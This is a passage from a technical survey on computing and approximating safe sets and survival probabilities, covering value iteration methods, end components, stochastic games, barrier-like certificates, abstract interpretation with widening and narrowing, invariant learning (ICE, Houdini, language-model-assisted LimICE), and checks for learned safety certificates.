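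A probability threshold turns these values back into a set, for example all the states from which the system survives the mission with probability at least 95%. If each computed value may be wrong by up to 0.01, states with a computed value of at least 0.96 certainly qualify, and those below 0.94 do not. If the probability of infinite-horizon survival is zero in every state, any positive threshold gives the empty set.

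A threshold can also apply to each step, so that the rule keeps an allowed state if the next state lies in the set with probability at least 1 − δ, rather than 1. This relaxed rule is also monotone, so it has a greatest fixed point, and from any state in that set the system survives n steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. With δ = 0.001, all the states in the opening example qualify. Tkachev and Abate use a similar relaxation as a test. If shrinking under the relaxed rule leads to the empty set, K contains no absorbing set; otherwise the test is inconclusive.

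If γ is the probability that a mission continues, as in the previous section, the mission ends at a random time. With a chance to end before each step and a failure risk of 0.1% per step, it ends without a failure with probability

(1 − γ) / (1 − 0.999γ).

This success rate is 91% at γ = 0.99, 50% at 0.999 and 9% at 0.9999. At γ = 0.999, a mission lasts about 1,000 steps on average if nothing goes wrong. Its success rate is higher than the 37% for a mission of exactly 1,000 steps because mission lengths are random and many are short. The discounted value is therefore meaningful only if γ matches the real mission length.

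### Waiting or trying

The survival probability can also be far from zero. The equation then has several solutions, and the one that iteration reaches depends on where it starts. For example, a robot might have two actions. If it waits, it stays where it is. If it tries to get home, it fails with probability 0.6 and arrives with probability 0.4, after which it is safe forever.

Let U be the lowest failure probability the robot can achieve. Waiting leaves this probability at U, and trying gives 0.6, so U = min(U, 0.6). Let V be the highest probability of getting home. For the same reason, V = max(V, 0.4). The highest probability of surviving, W, satisfies the same equation as V.

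| Quantity | Equation | Solutions | Iteration from 0 | Iteration from 1 | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest failure probability | U = min(U, 0.6) | 0 to 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Highest probability of getting home | V = max(V, 0.4) | 0.4 to 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Highest survival probability | W = max(W, 0.4) | 0.4 to 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

The second and third rows have the same equations but different correct answers. As with the loop 4–5, waiting forever counts as surviving but not as getting home, so the greatest solution is correct for survival and the least is correct for getting home.

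Iterating from 1 gives a failure probability of 0.6, although the robot can avoid failure entirely by waiting. This error is conservative, but it can still cause a crash, because at U = 0.6 the two actions look equally good, and a controller that breaks the tie by trying will fail 60% of the time.

The error in the probability of getting home is permissive, since the iteration stays at 1 when the true value is 0.4. At V = 1, waiting appears to guarantee arrival, while trying appears to succeed with probability only 0.4. A controller based on these values waits forever and never gets home.

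Even with the correct value V = 0.4, the two actions are tied. Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Weininger (2023), in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives*, break the tie by having the controller keep its previous choice as long as that choice is still among the best. When iteration starts from 0, trying is better in the first round, so the controller keeps trying once the tie appears.

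### End components

The loops that cause these errors are called end components. An end component is a set of states, together with some of their actions, where the chosen actions never lead out of the set, whatever the random outcome, and can take the system from any state in the set to any other. In the last example, the waiting robot forms an end component of one state. In the eight-state system, the end components are the parked state and the pair of states 4 and 5.

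In systems with choices, end components play the role that absorbing sets play under a fixed policy. Křetínský and colleagues note that every run of a finite system eventually stays inside one end component with probability one, whatever the policy. A run that never fails must therefore settle in an end component inside K. The highest survival probability is the highest probability of reaching such a component without failing first, which is again a least fixed point. An engineer can therefore compute survival by taking these end components as the safe seed and growing from there.

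Azeem, Křetínský and Weininger (2024), in *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games*, describe how iteration from above can give the wrong answer when the goal is to reach a target. They first assign the value 0 to states with no path to the target. Iteration from above then converges to the greatest fixed point, but the correct answer is the least fixed point. The two can differ only if end components are present.

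The usual fix when computing the highest probability of reaching a target is to merge each end component into a single state that keeps only the actions leading out. Merging leaves the probabilities unchanged because the system can reach the best exit with probability one from anywhere in the component. For the robot, merging removes the action "wait", and the equation becomes V = 0.4.

For the failure probability, the same deletion would give a unique but wrong solution, because without "wait" the equation becomes U = 0.6. The correct repair here is to assign 0 to every end component that contains no failure, because the controller can stay there forever.

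### Bounding the value from both sides

The standard way to compute such probabilities is value iteration, which starts from 0 and applies the equation until the values change by less than some ε. The values approach the correct solution, but ε does not bound the remaining error. Suppose that at each step a state moves to the target with probability r, stays where it is with probability p, and otherwise moves to a dead end. Each round adds p times what the previous round added, so the remaining error is p/(1 − p) times the latest change. At p = 0.99999, a change of one in a million leaves an error of about 0.1.

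Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, found such errors in PRISM and Storm, two widely used model checkers, which are programs that compute the probabilities of events in a given model. In a small test model the correct probability was 0.75, but with ε set to one in a million both programs returned 0.7248. Setting ε to one in a hundred million gave 0.7497. Since the values rise from 0, a failure probability computed this way is always too low, which is a permissive error. A survival probability computed from 1 downwards also errs on the permissive side, because it is too high when the iteration stops.

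Interval iteration adds a second sequence that starts from 1. The true value always lies between the two sequences, so the program can stop when they are less than 2ε apart and return the midpoint. The gap closes only after the program has dealt with the end components. Křetínský and colleagues give an example with two states that lead to each other. The second state also has an action that leads to the target, to a dead end or back to the same state, with probability 1/3 each. The true probability of reaching the target is 1/2. The bounds for the second state change as follows.

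| Round | Lower bound | Upper bound with the loop | Upper bound after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 4/9 | 1 | 5/9 |
| 3 | 13/27 | 1 | 14/27 |

Interval iteration can be slow. On Quatmann and Katoen's test model, it returned the right answer in both programs but needed about 300,000 rounds.

### Optimistic and sound value iteration

Ordinary value iteration is often accurate in practice and only lacks a proof of its accuracy. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, supply this proof by guessing an upper bound and checking it:

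1. Run ordinary value iteration from 0 until it stops.
2. Raise every value slightly to get a candidate upper bound u.
3. Apply the equation to u once. If no value goes up, u is a proven upper bound.
4. Otherwise, continue the ordinary iteration with a smaller ε and try again.

Step 3 uses Park induction, the rule that if a monotone map sends u to something no larger than u, then its least fixed point is no larger than u. This is the coinduction rule for safe sets with the order reversed.

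In Hartmanns and Kaminski's worked example, the true value is 0.5 and the first run stops at 0.42. The first guess, 0.47, rises to 0.476 when they apply the equation, so they reject it. After more iterations, they guess 0.524. This falls to 0.519 and no other value rises, so the true value is at most 0.519. The lower bound by then is 0.479.

The model in this example contains an end component that Hartmanns and Kaminski leave in place. Their method doesn't need to remove end components when computing maximum probabilities, because Park induction bounds the least fixed point however many other fixed points exist. For the robot's chance of getting home, ordinary iteration gives 0.4 and a guess of 0.45 passes the induction check immediately, whereas an upper sequence that starts from 1 stays at 1.

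The method might never finish, because a correct upper bound can keep failing the check in step 3. In tests on 94 problems, it always finished and usually took less than 50% longer than ordinary value iteration, which gave some wrong answers.

Sound value iteration, Quatmann and Katoen's method, extrapolates its bounds instead of guessing them. For each undecided state s, meaning one whose value is not yet known, it computes a(s), the probability of reaching the target within k steps, and b(s), the probability of still being in an undecided state after k steps. Let h be the highest true value among the undecided states. At the state with this value, h ≤ a + bh, because a run that is still undecided after k steps reaches the target with probability at most h. Rearranging gives h ≤ a/(1 − b), so the largest a/(1 − b) over all undecided states is an upper bound on h. By the same argument, the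 smallest is a lower bound on the lowest true value among these states.

Azeem and colleagues give an example where this saves many iterations. A state loops back to itself with probability 0.98 and moves to the target or a dead end with probability 0.01 each. After one step, a/(1 − b) = 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, which is the exact answer. Interval iteration needs 682 rounds to get within one in a million of it. In Quatmann and Katoen's tests on a broad set of benchmarks, the gain was smaller, with an average speed-up of about 20%.

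The formula fails if the system can stay undecided forever, because b is then 1 and the denominator is zero. The original method therefore required a model without end components. Azeem and colleagues removed this restriction and extended the method to games, where an opponent makes some of the choices.

### A verified implementation

A correct algorithm can still give wrong answers if the program contains a mistake or rounds numbers in the wrong direction. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) mention two cases in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*. The published pseudocode for sound value iteration had an omission that affected one of 78 benchmark models, and an existing implementation of interval iteration for expected rewards diverged on some inputs.

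Kohlen and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to check the mathematics and the program. They proved that after merging the relevant end components, the least and greatest fixed points coincide and the two bounds converge. They derived low-level code from the verified algorithm. The code rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so rounding can widen the interval but never exclude the true value. They report that the code runs about as fast as leading unverified tools.

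The proof for the final code guarantees that the bounds are correct after any number of rounds, but not that the rounded bounds come within ε of each other, because the convergence proof assumes exact arithmetic. The convergence proof also gives a very slow worst-case rate. If the smallest transition probability is 0.1 and the system may need five steps to reach a final state, it guarantees a precision of one in a million only after about seven million rounds. In practice, the method usually converges much faster.

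### Games against an opponent

A drone in gusty wind can be modelled as a game in which the controller chooses some moves, an opponent chooses others and chance decides the rest. Merging end components no longer works in such a game, because the opponent may stop the controller from reaching the best exit, and states in the same component can then have different values.

Křetínský and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-state loop. At state p, the controller can leave for a place worth 0.1 or move to q. At state q, the opponent can leave for a place worth 0.8 or move back to p. The values satisfy

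x(p) = max{0.1, x(q)} and x(q) = min{0.8, x(p)}.

Any number from 0.1 to 0.8, assigned to both states, is a solution. If the controller wants to reach a target, circling forever has value 0, so the controller leaves and the true value is 0.1. If the controller only wants to avoid failure, circling forever has value 1, so the opponent has to leave and the true value is 0.8.

One repair is called deflating. The algorithm uses its current estimates to guess which states have the same value, and lowers their upper bounds to the value of the controller's best exit. In the loop above, with a target to reach, this lowers both bounds from 0.8 to 0.1. The algorithm does not merge the states permanently, because a later estimate may show that the guess was wrong. Křetínský and colleagues turn this idea into a general method that also covers total and long-run average rewards, for which value iteration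 on games previously had no reliable stopping rule.

They also give a simpler method, which fixes any strategy for the opponent, even a poor one, and computes the best the controller can do against it. The result is an upper bound on the value of the game, because a better opponent could only lower what the controller achieves. Fixing the controller's strategy gives a lower bound in the same way. Computing each bound is a problem with only one decision-maker, which the methods above can already solve. The strategies come from ordinary value iteration, and the two bounds meet once it has produced a best strategy for each side.

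### Bounding the probability without solving the equation

A proof of safety needs only a lower bound on the survival probability. Xue (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification*, obtains one by replacing the equation for the failure probability with inequalities. For a system without a control input, find a function v such that:

- v(x) ≥ 0 everywhere;
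- v(x) ≥ 1 at every failure;
- at every allowed state, v(x) is at least the average of v over the next states.

The system then survives forever from x with probability at least 1 − v(x). Xue calls these conditions barrier-like, after the barrier certificates that engineers use to prove safety. They work for the same reason as optimistic value iteration. Any v that meets them is at least as large as the least solution of the equation, which is the true failure probability. That probability also meets the conditions, so a certificate for the best possible bound always exists.

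The spurious solution v = 1 also meets the conditions, but it proves only that the survival probability is at least zero. Choosing the wrong solution is therefore a conservative error. A search for v may fail even when a useful one exists, for example because it covers only low-degree polynomials.

Tkachev and Abate study a system for which v is easy to find. The next state is μx + σxξ, where ξ is a standard normal random number, so the noise shrinks as the system approaches 0. The allowed states again run from −1 to 1. When μ = σ = 0.5, one suitable choice is v(x) = x². The average of v over the next states is (μ² + σ²)x² = 0.5x², which is below v(x), and v is at least 1 at every failure. The system therefore survives forever with probability at least 99% from x = 0.1 and at least 75% from x = 0.5.

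Wu and colleagues split the problem in two. They first compute a robust invariant set, then look for a second function h that is at most zero at failures and grows by a factor of at least γ > 1 in each step outside that set. If h is at least β at the start and never exceeds H outside the invariant set, this growth can continue for at most

N = ⌊log(H/β) / log γ⌋ + 1

steps before the system enters the invariant set. They use sampled disturbances to show, with a chosen confidence, that each step produces the required growth with probability at least 1 − ε. The system then reaches the invariant set with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴺ and stays there forever. With H = 1, β = 0.1, γ = 1.1 and ε = 0.001, N is 25 and the system survives forever with probability at least 97.5%. The risk per step is the same 0.1% as in the opening example, but it ends when the system enters the invariant set.

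## Approximating the set on the safe side: lessons from static program analysis

A program with three 32-bit integer variables has 2⁹⁶ states, about 8 × 10²⁸, so no computer can list the safe ones. Static program analysis, which proves facts about a program without running it, describes sets of states by simple shapes. A box gives one interval per variable, so it takes only six numbers. A polyhedron can also relate the variables through linear inequalities such as x + y ≤ 10. Most sets don't match any such shape exactly, so the analysis has to round them, and a proof is valid only if every rounding goes in the right direction.

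### Widening and narrowing

*Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) sets out the general theory of this kind of rounding. The available shapes form an abstract domain, and each operation on sets has an abstract version that works on shapes. For reachable states, the abstract version is sound if its result contains every state that the exact operation would produce. With intervals, for example, the set {1, 9} becomes [1, 9], which adds seven integers that the program may never produce.

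Rounding alone does not make the iteration stop. Monniaux (2018), in *A minimalistic look at widening operators*, gives the example of a program that starts at 0 and adds 1 forever, so the intervals [0, 0], [0, 1], [0, 2] and so on keep growing. The usual remedy is a widening operator, which combines the old and new shapes into one that contains both and ensures that every such sequence stops growing after finitely many steps. The simplest widening for intervals keeps each bound that did not move. If a bound did move, it is replaced with infinity, or negative infinity for a lower bound.

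Consider a loop that sets i to 0 and then adds 1 as long as i is below 100. The values of i at the top of the loop are the least fixed point of

G(X) = {0} ∪ {x + 1 : x ∈ X and x < 100}.

The analysis goes as follows:

1. It starts with [0, 0].
2. G gives [0, 1]. The upper bound has moved, so widening returns [0, ∞).
3. G([0, ∞)) = [0, 100], which lies inside [0, ∞), so the widening phase ends.
4. Narrowing replaces [0, ∞) with the more precise [0, 100]. Applying G again changes nothing.

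Widening makes the number of rounds independent of the loop's limit. Without it, the analysis would need 100 rounds here, and a million for a loop that counts to a million.

Widening only produces a guess, which the check in step 3 must verify. By Park induction, any set I with G(I) ⊆ I contains the least fixed point, however the analysis found I. Monniaux calls such a set a post-fixpoint. This inclusion is the reverse of the one that defines control invariant sets. He also notes that the proof does not require the abstract operation to be monotone.

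Narrowing is sound because applying the monotone operator G to a set never takes it below a fixed point that it contains, so the user can stop at any time. For the same reason, narrowing cannot descend past a larger fixed point. Narrowing works for the counter because {0, …, 100} is the only solution made up of nonnegative numbers. Suppose the program keeps running after the count and leaves i unchanged once it is 100 or more. Every number above 100 then supports itself, as the loop 4–5 did in the eight-state example. The interval [0, ∞) is a fixed point, and narrowing stays there, although i never exceeds 100.

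*A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2003) describes Astrée, an analyzer that used widening followed by narrowing on control programs of up to 132,000 lines of C. Astrée checks for errors such as division by zero and access outside an array. It reports an alarm wherever its set of possible states includes an error, so sets that are too large produce false alarms. If 5% of the checks in a program of a few hundred thousand lines gave false alarms, ruling them out by hand would take several person-years.

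To reduce false alarms, Blanchet and colleagues started with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so nearly every alarm was presumably false, and traced the alarms back to their causes. One remedy was widening with thresholds, which moves a changing bound to the next value on a list instead of to infinity. With 100 on the list, the analysis of the counter goes straight to [0, 100], even in the version where narrowing fails.

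### Which side is the safe side

To prove that a program cannot reach a failure, an analysis must approximate the reachable states with a superset, so that it doesn't overlook any state the program can enter. A safe set must instead be approximated with a subset, because every state in the approximation is claimed to be safe.

| Exact set | Sound approximation | Sound but useless answer |
|---|---|---|
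| Reachable states | Contains it | All states |
| Doomed states | Contains it | All states |
| Viability kernel | Lies inside it | The empty set |
| Return set | Lies inside it | The empty set |

Whether to approximate a set from above or below depends on how the set is used, not on whether it is a least or greatest fixed point. The reachable set and the return set are both least fixed points, but the safe approximation is a superset for the reachable set and a subset for the return set.

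This makes the viability kernel awkward to approximate with standard tools. Stopping a shrinking iteration early leaves states in the set from which failure is unavoidable. Narrowing does not help, because it also approaches the kernel from above and may stop before reaching it. A safe approximation requires an operator that overshoots downwards, to a set inside the kernel, and few abstract domains have one.

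### Taking the complement of the doomed set

A common workaround is to compute a superset U of the doomed set, using the operator D and ordinary widening, and then take the complement. The complement contains no doomed states because U contains them all. If U is stable, meaning that D(U) ⊆ U, the complement S satisfies S ⊆ F(S) and is therefore control invariant. The eight-state example shows why stability matters when building a filter. The set {4,6,7,8} contains every doomed state but is not stable. Its complement {1,2,3,5} contains only safe states, yet the only action at 5 leads out of the set.

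The method can fail badly with widening. Suppose the analysis of the eight-state system can store only intervals of state numbers and starts widening in the third round. The first two rounds give [8, 8] and [7, 8]. The third adds state 6, which moves the lower bound again, so widening drops the bound to the lowest state number and the interval becomes [1, 8].

The analysis now classifies every state as doomed, so its safe set is empty. Narrowing cannot recover any safe states because "every state is doomed" is already a fixed point of D. The result is sound but useless. A collapsed safety critic reaches the same spurious fixed point in a different way.

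With a threshold at 6, widening instead stops at the stable interval [6, 8], whose complement is the exact kernel. Other thresholds give worse results.

| Threshold | Result of widening | After narrowing | States called safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | [1, 8] | [1, 8] | None |
| 6 | [6, 8] | [6, 8] | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 5 | [1, 8] | [1, 8] | None |
| 4 | [4, 8] | [4, 8] | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | [3, 8] | [4, 8] | 1, 2, 3 |

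A threshold at 5 fails because [5, 8] is not stable. The only action at 4 leads to 5, so 4 also counts as doomed. The bound then moves again, with no threshold left to stop it. With a threshold at 3, narrowing recovers state 3, which can move to 2, but it cannot recover 4 or 5, because each now counts as doomed as long as the other does.

The numbering of the states also matters. If the wall were numbered 0 instead of 8, the second round would give {0, 7}. The smallest interval containing both contains every state, so no threshold could help. The choice of shape can decide whether the analysis finds any safe states, as with the circling point that square cells could not describe.

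### Necessary and sufficient preconditions

Program analysts often want to know which inputs to a program are safe, rather than whether all of them are. A precondition is a condition on the inputs. A sufficient precondition guarantees that no run fails, while a necessary one excludes only inputs for which every run fails. The two differ when a run depends on something the analysis cannot predict, such as a sensor reading.

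*Inferring sufficient conditions with backward polyhedral under-approximations* (Miné, 2012) illustrates the difference between necessary and sufficient conditions with a loop that runs 100 times. The variable j starts between 0 and 10, each iteration adds an unpredictable amount between 0 and 1, and j must not exceed 105 at the end. Every starting value has a run that succeeds, such as the one that always adds 0, so the necessary condition excludes no starting value. The sufficient condition is that j starts at 5 or less, because the loop can add up to 100.

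Sometimes the sufficient condition is useless. Cousot, Cousot and colleagues (2013) describe a loop that goes one position past the end of an array but may return early after any step. Whatever the array's length, some run fails, so the weakest sufficient condition, the one that permits the most inputs, is "false", which permits none. Their method instead infers that the array must not be empty, which is a necessary condition because the first access to an empty array fails in every run.

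For safe sets, whether to use the necessary or the sufficient condition depends on whether a controller or the environment makes the unpredictable choices. If a controller decides when the loop returns, one good run is enough because the controller can pick it, so the necessary condition describes the viability kernel. If the environment decides, every successor of a safe state must be safe, and the sufficient condition describes the largest safe set. A designer who requires only one safe action when the environment makes the choice will classify dangerous states as safe.

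*An iterative approach to precondition inference using constrained Horn clauses* (Kafle, Gallagher and colleagues, 2018) finds sufficient conditions for safety by computing a superset of the unsafe inputs and taking its complement. Its running example has two integers, a and b. The program replaces a with its distance from 100, then subtracts 2 from b that many times, and b must not be 0 at the end. The unsafe inputs therefore satisfy b = |2a − 200|, which is a V-shaped line in the plane.

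The smallest polyhedron that contains the V also contains everything above it, so its complement excludes many safe inputs, such as a = 100 and b = 5, for which the subtraction loop never runs. Kafle and colleagues avoid this by repeatedly transforming the program into specialised versions that separate different cases. Once inputs with a ≤ 100 are separated from those with a > 100, a polyhedron can describe each arm of the V exactly, because each arm is straight. The complement of the two arms is the exact safety condition, b ≠ |2a − 200|.

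### Approximating the safe set from inside

Miné more directly computes a subset of the greatest fixed point. The rule keeps a state only if all its successors stay in the set, because the environment chooses which successor occurs. When a backward step cannot compute the resulting set exactly, it must return a subset of it.

Suppose a program runs a branch only if it passes the test y ≤ 0, and the branch is safe from states with 0 ≤ x ≤ 5 and y ≤ 0. Before the test, every state with y > 0 is also safe as far as this branch is concerned, because the program skips the branch. The exact safe set is therefore the union of the strip 0 ≤ x ≤ 5 and the half-plane y > 0, which is not a polyhedron. Miné drops the condition y ≤ 0 and keeps only the strip, which lies inside the exact set.

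With this treatment of tests, an empty set also need not spread through the whole program. If the analyzer cannot handle an instruction, it can soundly return the empty set there. As it continues backward, it may still find inputs that avoid the branch containing that instruction. In the eight-state system, by contrast, an iteration that reaches the empty set never leaves it.

Miné defines a lower widening, which stops the shrinking by jumping below the greatest fixed point. For a bounded polyhedron, it keeps only the corners of the old set that still lie in the new one and forms the smallest polyhedron containing them. This can eliminate the whole set, as it does for Rungger and Tabuada's triangle. Each pass raises the triangle's lower edge, so the widening drops both lower corners and keeps only the top one. No controller can hold the system at a single point against the disturbance, so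 the next pass leaves the empty set.

Lower widening with thresholds also keeps any point on the threshold list that lies in both the old and the new set. If the list contains the two points where the sides of the triangle reach height 26.5, the first pass returns the exact largest safe set, which ordinary shrinking approaches but never reaches. However, the analyst would have to guess that height.

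Miné's analyzer found the condition j ≤ 5 in the example above, but it handled only a toy language, and he described the method as preliminary and largely untried. *Generation of Violation Witnesses by Under Approximating Abstract Interpretation* later extended it towards C programs by adding support for user input and integers that wrap around on overflow. It also explored unions of several shapes, which leave out less of the exact set when that set is not convex.

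*Backward Analysis via Over-Approximate Abstraction and Under-Approximate Subtraction* (Bakhirkin, Berdine and Piterman) replaces the greatest fixed point with a least one. The analysis starts from a recurrent set, a set of states where the program can loop forever, which plays much the same role as a safe seed. It then works backwards, adding states with ordinary widening. Widening may add unsafe states, so the analysis subtracts a separately computed superset of the unsafe states, and only this subtraction has to err towards a smaller set.

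Subtraction is easier than taking a complement because it only has to remove shapes from an existing list. If the safe candidates are a list of boxes, the analysis can delete each box that overlaps an unsafe one. But the result always lies outside the superset of unsafe states, so if widening has inflated that superset to include every state, as in the eight-state example without a threshold, subtraction also returns the empty set.

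### Learning an invariant from three kinds of examples

The methods described so far derive each set from the program's instructions. A learner can instead guess an invariant from example states and leave the proof to a checker.

ICE is a framework for this kind of learning. Bouajjani, Boutglay and Habermehl (2022), in *Data-driven Numerical Invariant Synthesis with Automatic Generation of Attributes*, describe it as an exchange between a learner, which knows nothing about the program, and a teacher, which checks each guess. If a guess violates one of the three conditions for an invariant, the teacher returns a matching counterexample:

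- a positive example, which is a starting state that the guess leaves out;
- a negative example, which is a failure state that the guess includes;
- an implication s → s′, where the guess includes s but not its successor s′.

The learner then proposes a new guess that agrees with all the examples so far.

Implications are necessary because the teacher often can't determine which label is right. Suppose the car starts at 2 in the eight-state system, with the policy that goes from 3 to 2, and the learner guesses {1,2,4}. The guess fails because 4 leads to 5, which is outside the set. Adding 5 gives the invariant {1,2,4,5}, and removing 4 gives the invariant {1,2}. Labelling 5 positive would rule out {1,2}, and labelling 4 negative would rule out {1,2,4,5}. The implication 4 → 5 rules out the wrong guess but keeps both invariants.

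*Abstract Learning Frameworks for Synthesis* (Löding, Madhusudan and Neider, 2015) calls a teacher honest if its examples never exclude an acceptable answer. Positive and negative labels suffice in ordinary classification because there is one right answer, but an invariant problem can have many, and the teacher has only the conditions they must satisfy.

Labels also spread along implications. If s is positive, so is s′, and if s′ is negative, so is s. In the example, a negative label on the wall spreads back to 7 and then to 6, the order in which D adds doomed states. Positive labels spread forwards, as in the iteration for reachable states. A state that no label reaches stays open.

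With bootstrapping, a mistake about the loop between states 4 and 5 can become permanent. An ICE learner instead records only the implications 4 → 5 and 5 → 4, so its set must include both states or neither, and later evidence about one determines whether both belong. Without such evidence, ICE accepts any invariant and does not look for the largest.

Bouajjani and colleagues build on a version in which the learner is a decision tree whose tests are inequalities on the program's variables. They add a way to find useful inequalities. They enclose the positive examples in convex shapes that contain no negative ones, and use the sides of these shapes as candidate tests. The shapes usually fit the examples too tightly to be invariants, but the tree keeps only the tests it needs to separate the examples. This often removes unnecessary bounds, much as widening does.

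The exchange may never end, because the learner can keep proposing new wrong guesses. Löding and colleagues prove that it ends if the learner has only finitely many guesses to choose from, or if it always proposes a simplest formula consistent with the examples. The second result requires that the learner's language can express an invariant and that, for any given formula, only finitely many formulas are as simple or simpler.

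### Houdini and another reversal of order

Houdini, an older algorithm, learns from a fixed list of candidate predicates, conditions that may or may not hold throughout a run. It first assumes that all of them hold, then deletes each one that a counterexample refutes. For the loop that counts to 100, the list might contain i = 0, "i is even", i ≤ 50, i ≤ 100 and i ≥ 0. All five hold when the loop starts.

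| Predicates left | States that satisfy all of them | Step that refutes some |
|---|---|---|
| i = 0, i is even, i ≤ 50, i ≤ 100, i ≥ 0 | {0} | 0 → 1 |
| i ≤ 50, i ≤ 100, i ≥ 0 | {0, …, 50} | 50 → 51 |
| i ≤ 100, i ≥ 0 | {0, …, 100} | None |

The list of predicates shrinks while the set of states grows, because fewer conditions admit more states. Houdini therefore computes a greatest fixed point among sets of predicates, which corresponds to the smallest invariant the candidates can describe. If that invariant contains a failure state, every other invariant built by combining the candidates with "and" does too, so the user needs new candidates.

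Houdini never deletes a predicate that belongs in the final answer. Let P be the largest set of candidates that hold at the start and that the loop preserves together. While the current list includes all of P, any state that satisfies the list also satisfies P, and its successor satisfies P too. A counterexample can therefore refute only predicates outside P. With n candidates, the algorithm makes at most n deletions. It needs no widening because the candidate list already restricts the possible bounds, as thresholds would.

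This argument relies on the intersection of two invariants also being an invariant, which is true under a fixed policy. It can fail when a controller can choose between actions, as it did for {1,2,3} and {3,4,5} in the original eight-state system. If each of these sets is described by its own predicate, deleting either predicate leaves a control invariant set, and the counterexample does not determine which to delete. Houdini is therefore suited to proving that one policy is safe, not to finding the kernel.

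The checker can also be too weak to confirm a true predicate. For programs with complicated data structures, checkers are often sound but incomplete, so a failed proof may not come with a real counterexample. *Invariant Synthesis for Incomplete Verification Engines* (Neider, Garg and colleagues, 2017) describes a method in which the checker returns a logical constraint that captures what it could not prove. The learner uses this constraint to avoid guesses that would fail for the same reason. The method finds an invariant that the checker can prove, if the fixed list of predicates can express one.

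### Invariants from language models

Language models can supply the candidates. *LimICE* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) prompts a model for simple conditions on a program's variables, combines them into short formulas, and checks each formula with a solver. It collects lemmas instead of requiring a complete invariant at once. Each lemma must hold at the start and, given the earlier lemmas, still hold after one pass of the loop.

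The order of the lemmas can matter. Suppose x and y start at 0, and each pass of a loop adds y to x and then adds 1 to y. Knowing only that x ≥ 0 before a pass does not guarantee that x ≥ 0 after it, since x might be 0 and y might be −5. But if y ≥ 0 before a pass, then y ≥ 0 after it, so LimICE can establish y ≥ 0 first and then use that lemma to establish x ≥ 0.

When the lemmas do not yet prove the required property, LimICE can give them to the model and prompt it for what is missing. If it runs out of combinations to try, LimICE falls back on the decision-tree version of ICE. Each lemma also removes the counterexamples it already handles, which shrinks the remaining search.

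Fan and colleagues tested LimICE on 367 problems with linear arithmetic and 50 with nonlinear arithmetic, with a limit of ten minutes per problem. The three methods that use a language model all ran on DeepSeek V3.2. Each method's average time covers only the problems it solved.

| Method | Uses a language model | Linear solved (of 367) | Average time | Nonlinear solved (of 50) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
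| LimICE | Yes | 349 | 15.2 s | 47 | 8.8 s |
| Clause2Inv | Yes | 311 | 23.7 s | 38 | 23.5 s |
| LaM4Inv | Yes | 292 | 28.0 s | 31 | 40.7 s |
| ICE-DT-Interval | No | 263 | 3.5 s | 16 | 155.9 s |
| LIPuS | No | Not tested | – | 20 | 6.3 s |

The gap was widest on 54 new linear problems adapted from a collection used in solver competitions. LimICE solved 37 of them, Clause2Inv 22 and ICE-DT-Interval 12. With a much smaller model of 7 billion parameters, LimICE still solved 326 linear problems, more than Clause2Inv did with DeepSeek. With that smaller model, it solved only 32 nonlinear problems, probably because the decision-tree fallback uses only linear conditions.

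A wrong suggestion from the language model wastes time but cannot make the proof wrong, because the solver checks every lemma. The model's errors can therefore be in either direction.

### Neural networks have no built-in safe side

A safety critic also generalises from examples, but unlike widening in program analysis, it can err in either direction. Widening for reachable states returns, by definition, a set that contains both of its inputs. A neural network fitted to samples has no such property, so its set may include doomed states and leave out safe ones at the same time. Starting the iteration from the correct side does not help once the network's errors have pushed its set past the true boundary.

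Training can make one kind of error rarer. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to imitate sound deduction on Sudoku puzzles. The program keeps a set of possible digits for each cell and removes digits step by step. A wrong removal is permanent, as it is when shrinking a safe set. The training penalty therefore weights errors on digits that should stay eight times as heavily as errors on digits that should go. The program can also give up on a puzzle instead of answering.

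It gave a wrong answer in only 4 of 1.27 million puzzle evaluations. Still, Davis and colleagues say they measured soundness, whereas hand-written deduction rules guarantee it. Their measurement applies to puzzles like those in the test, but a controller may take a robot into states unlike any in its training data.

Mistakes in Sudoku are also easy to catch because anyone can check a finished grid against the rules, which would expose all four wrong answers. Verifying a proposed safe set S requires checking that S ⊆ F(S) holds at every state in S. For a neural network with continuous inputs, this can be harder than training the network.

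## Checking a learned certificate

A reviewer often has to decide whether to rely on a finished safe set without knowing how the learner found it. The reviewer should check, in order, whether the set is sound, whether it is useful, whether it could be larger, and how far it can be from the viability kernel. Soundness comes first because an unsound set guarantees nothing, however large it is.

The eight-state example provides four candidates. State 1 is a parked car, 2 leads to 1, 3 leads to 2 or 4, 4 and 5 lead to each other, and 6 leads to 7, which leads to the wall at 8. Suppose the car must start at 2.

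| Candidate | Sound? | Contains the start? | Could it be larger? | Relation to the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | Yes | No | Yes, by {1,2,3,4,5} | Inner bound |
| {1,2,3} | Yes | Yes | Yes, by {4,5} | Inner bound |
| {1,2,3,4,5} | Yes | Yes | No | Equal |
| {1,2,3,4,5,6} | No, 6 fails | Yes | No | Outer bound |

### Soundness

The test is S ⊆ F(S), which means that every state in S must be allowed and have an action that leads into S. By coinduction, a set that passes contains no doomed state. The last candidate fails because the only action at 6 leads to 7, which is outside the set.

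A state can fail the test without being doomed. For example, the candidate {2} fails only because it leaves out 1. The reviewer can add the missing support or remove the failing state, then test again. Removing 6 from the last candidate leaves the kernel, which passes.

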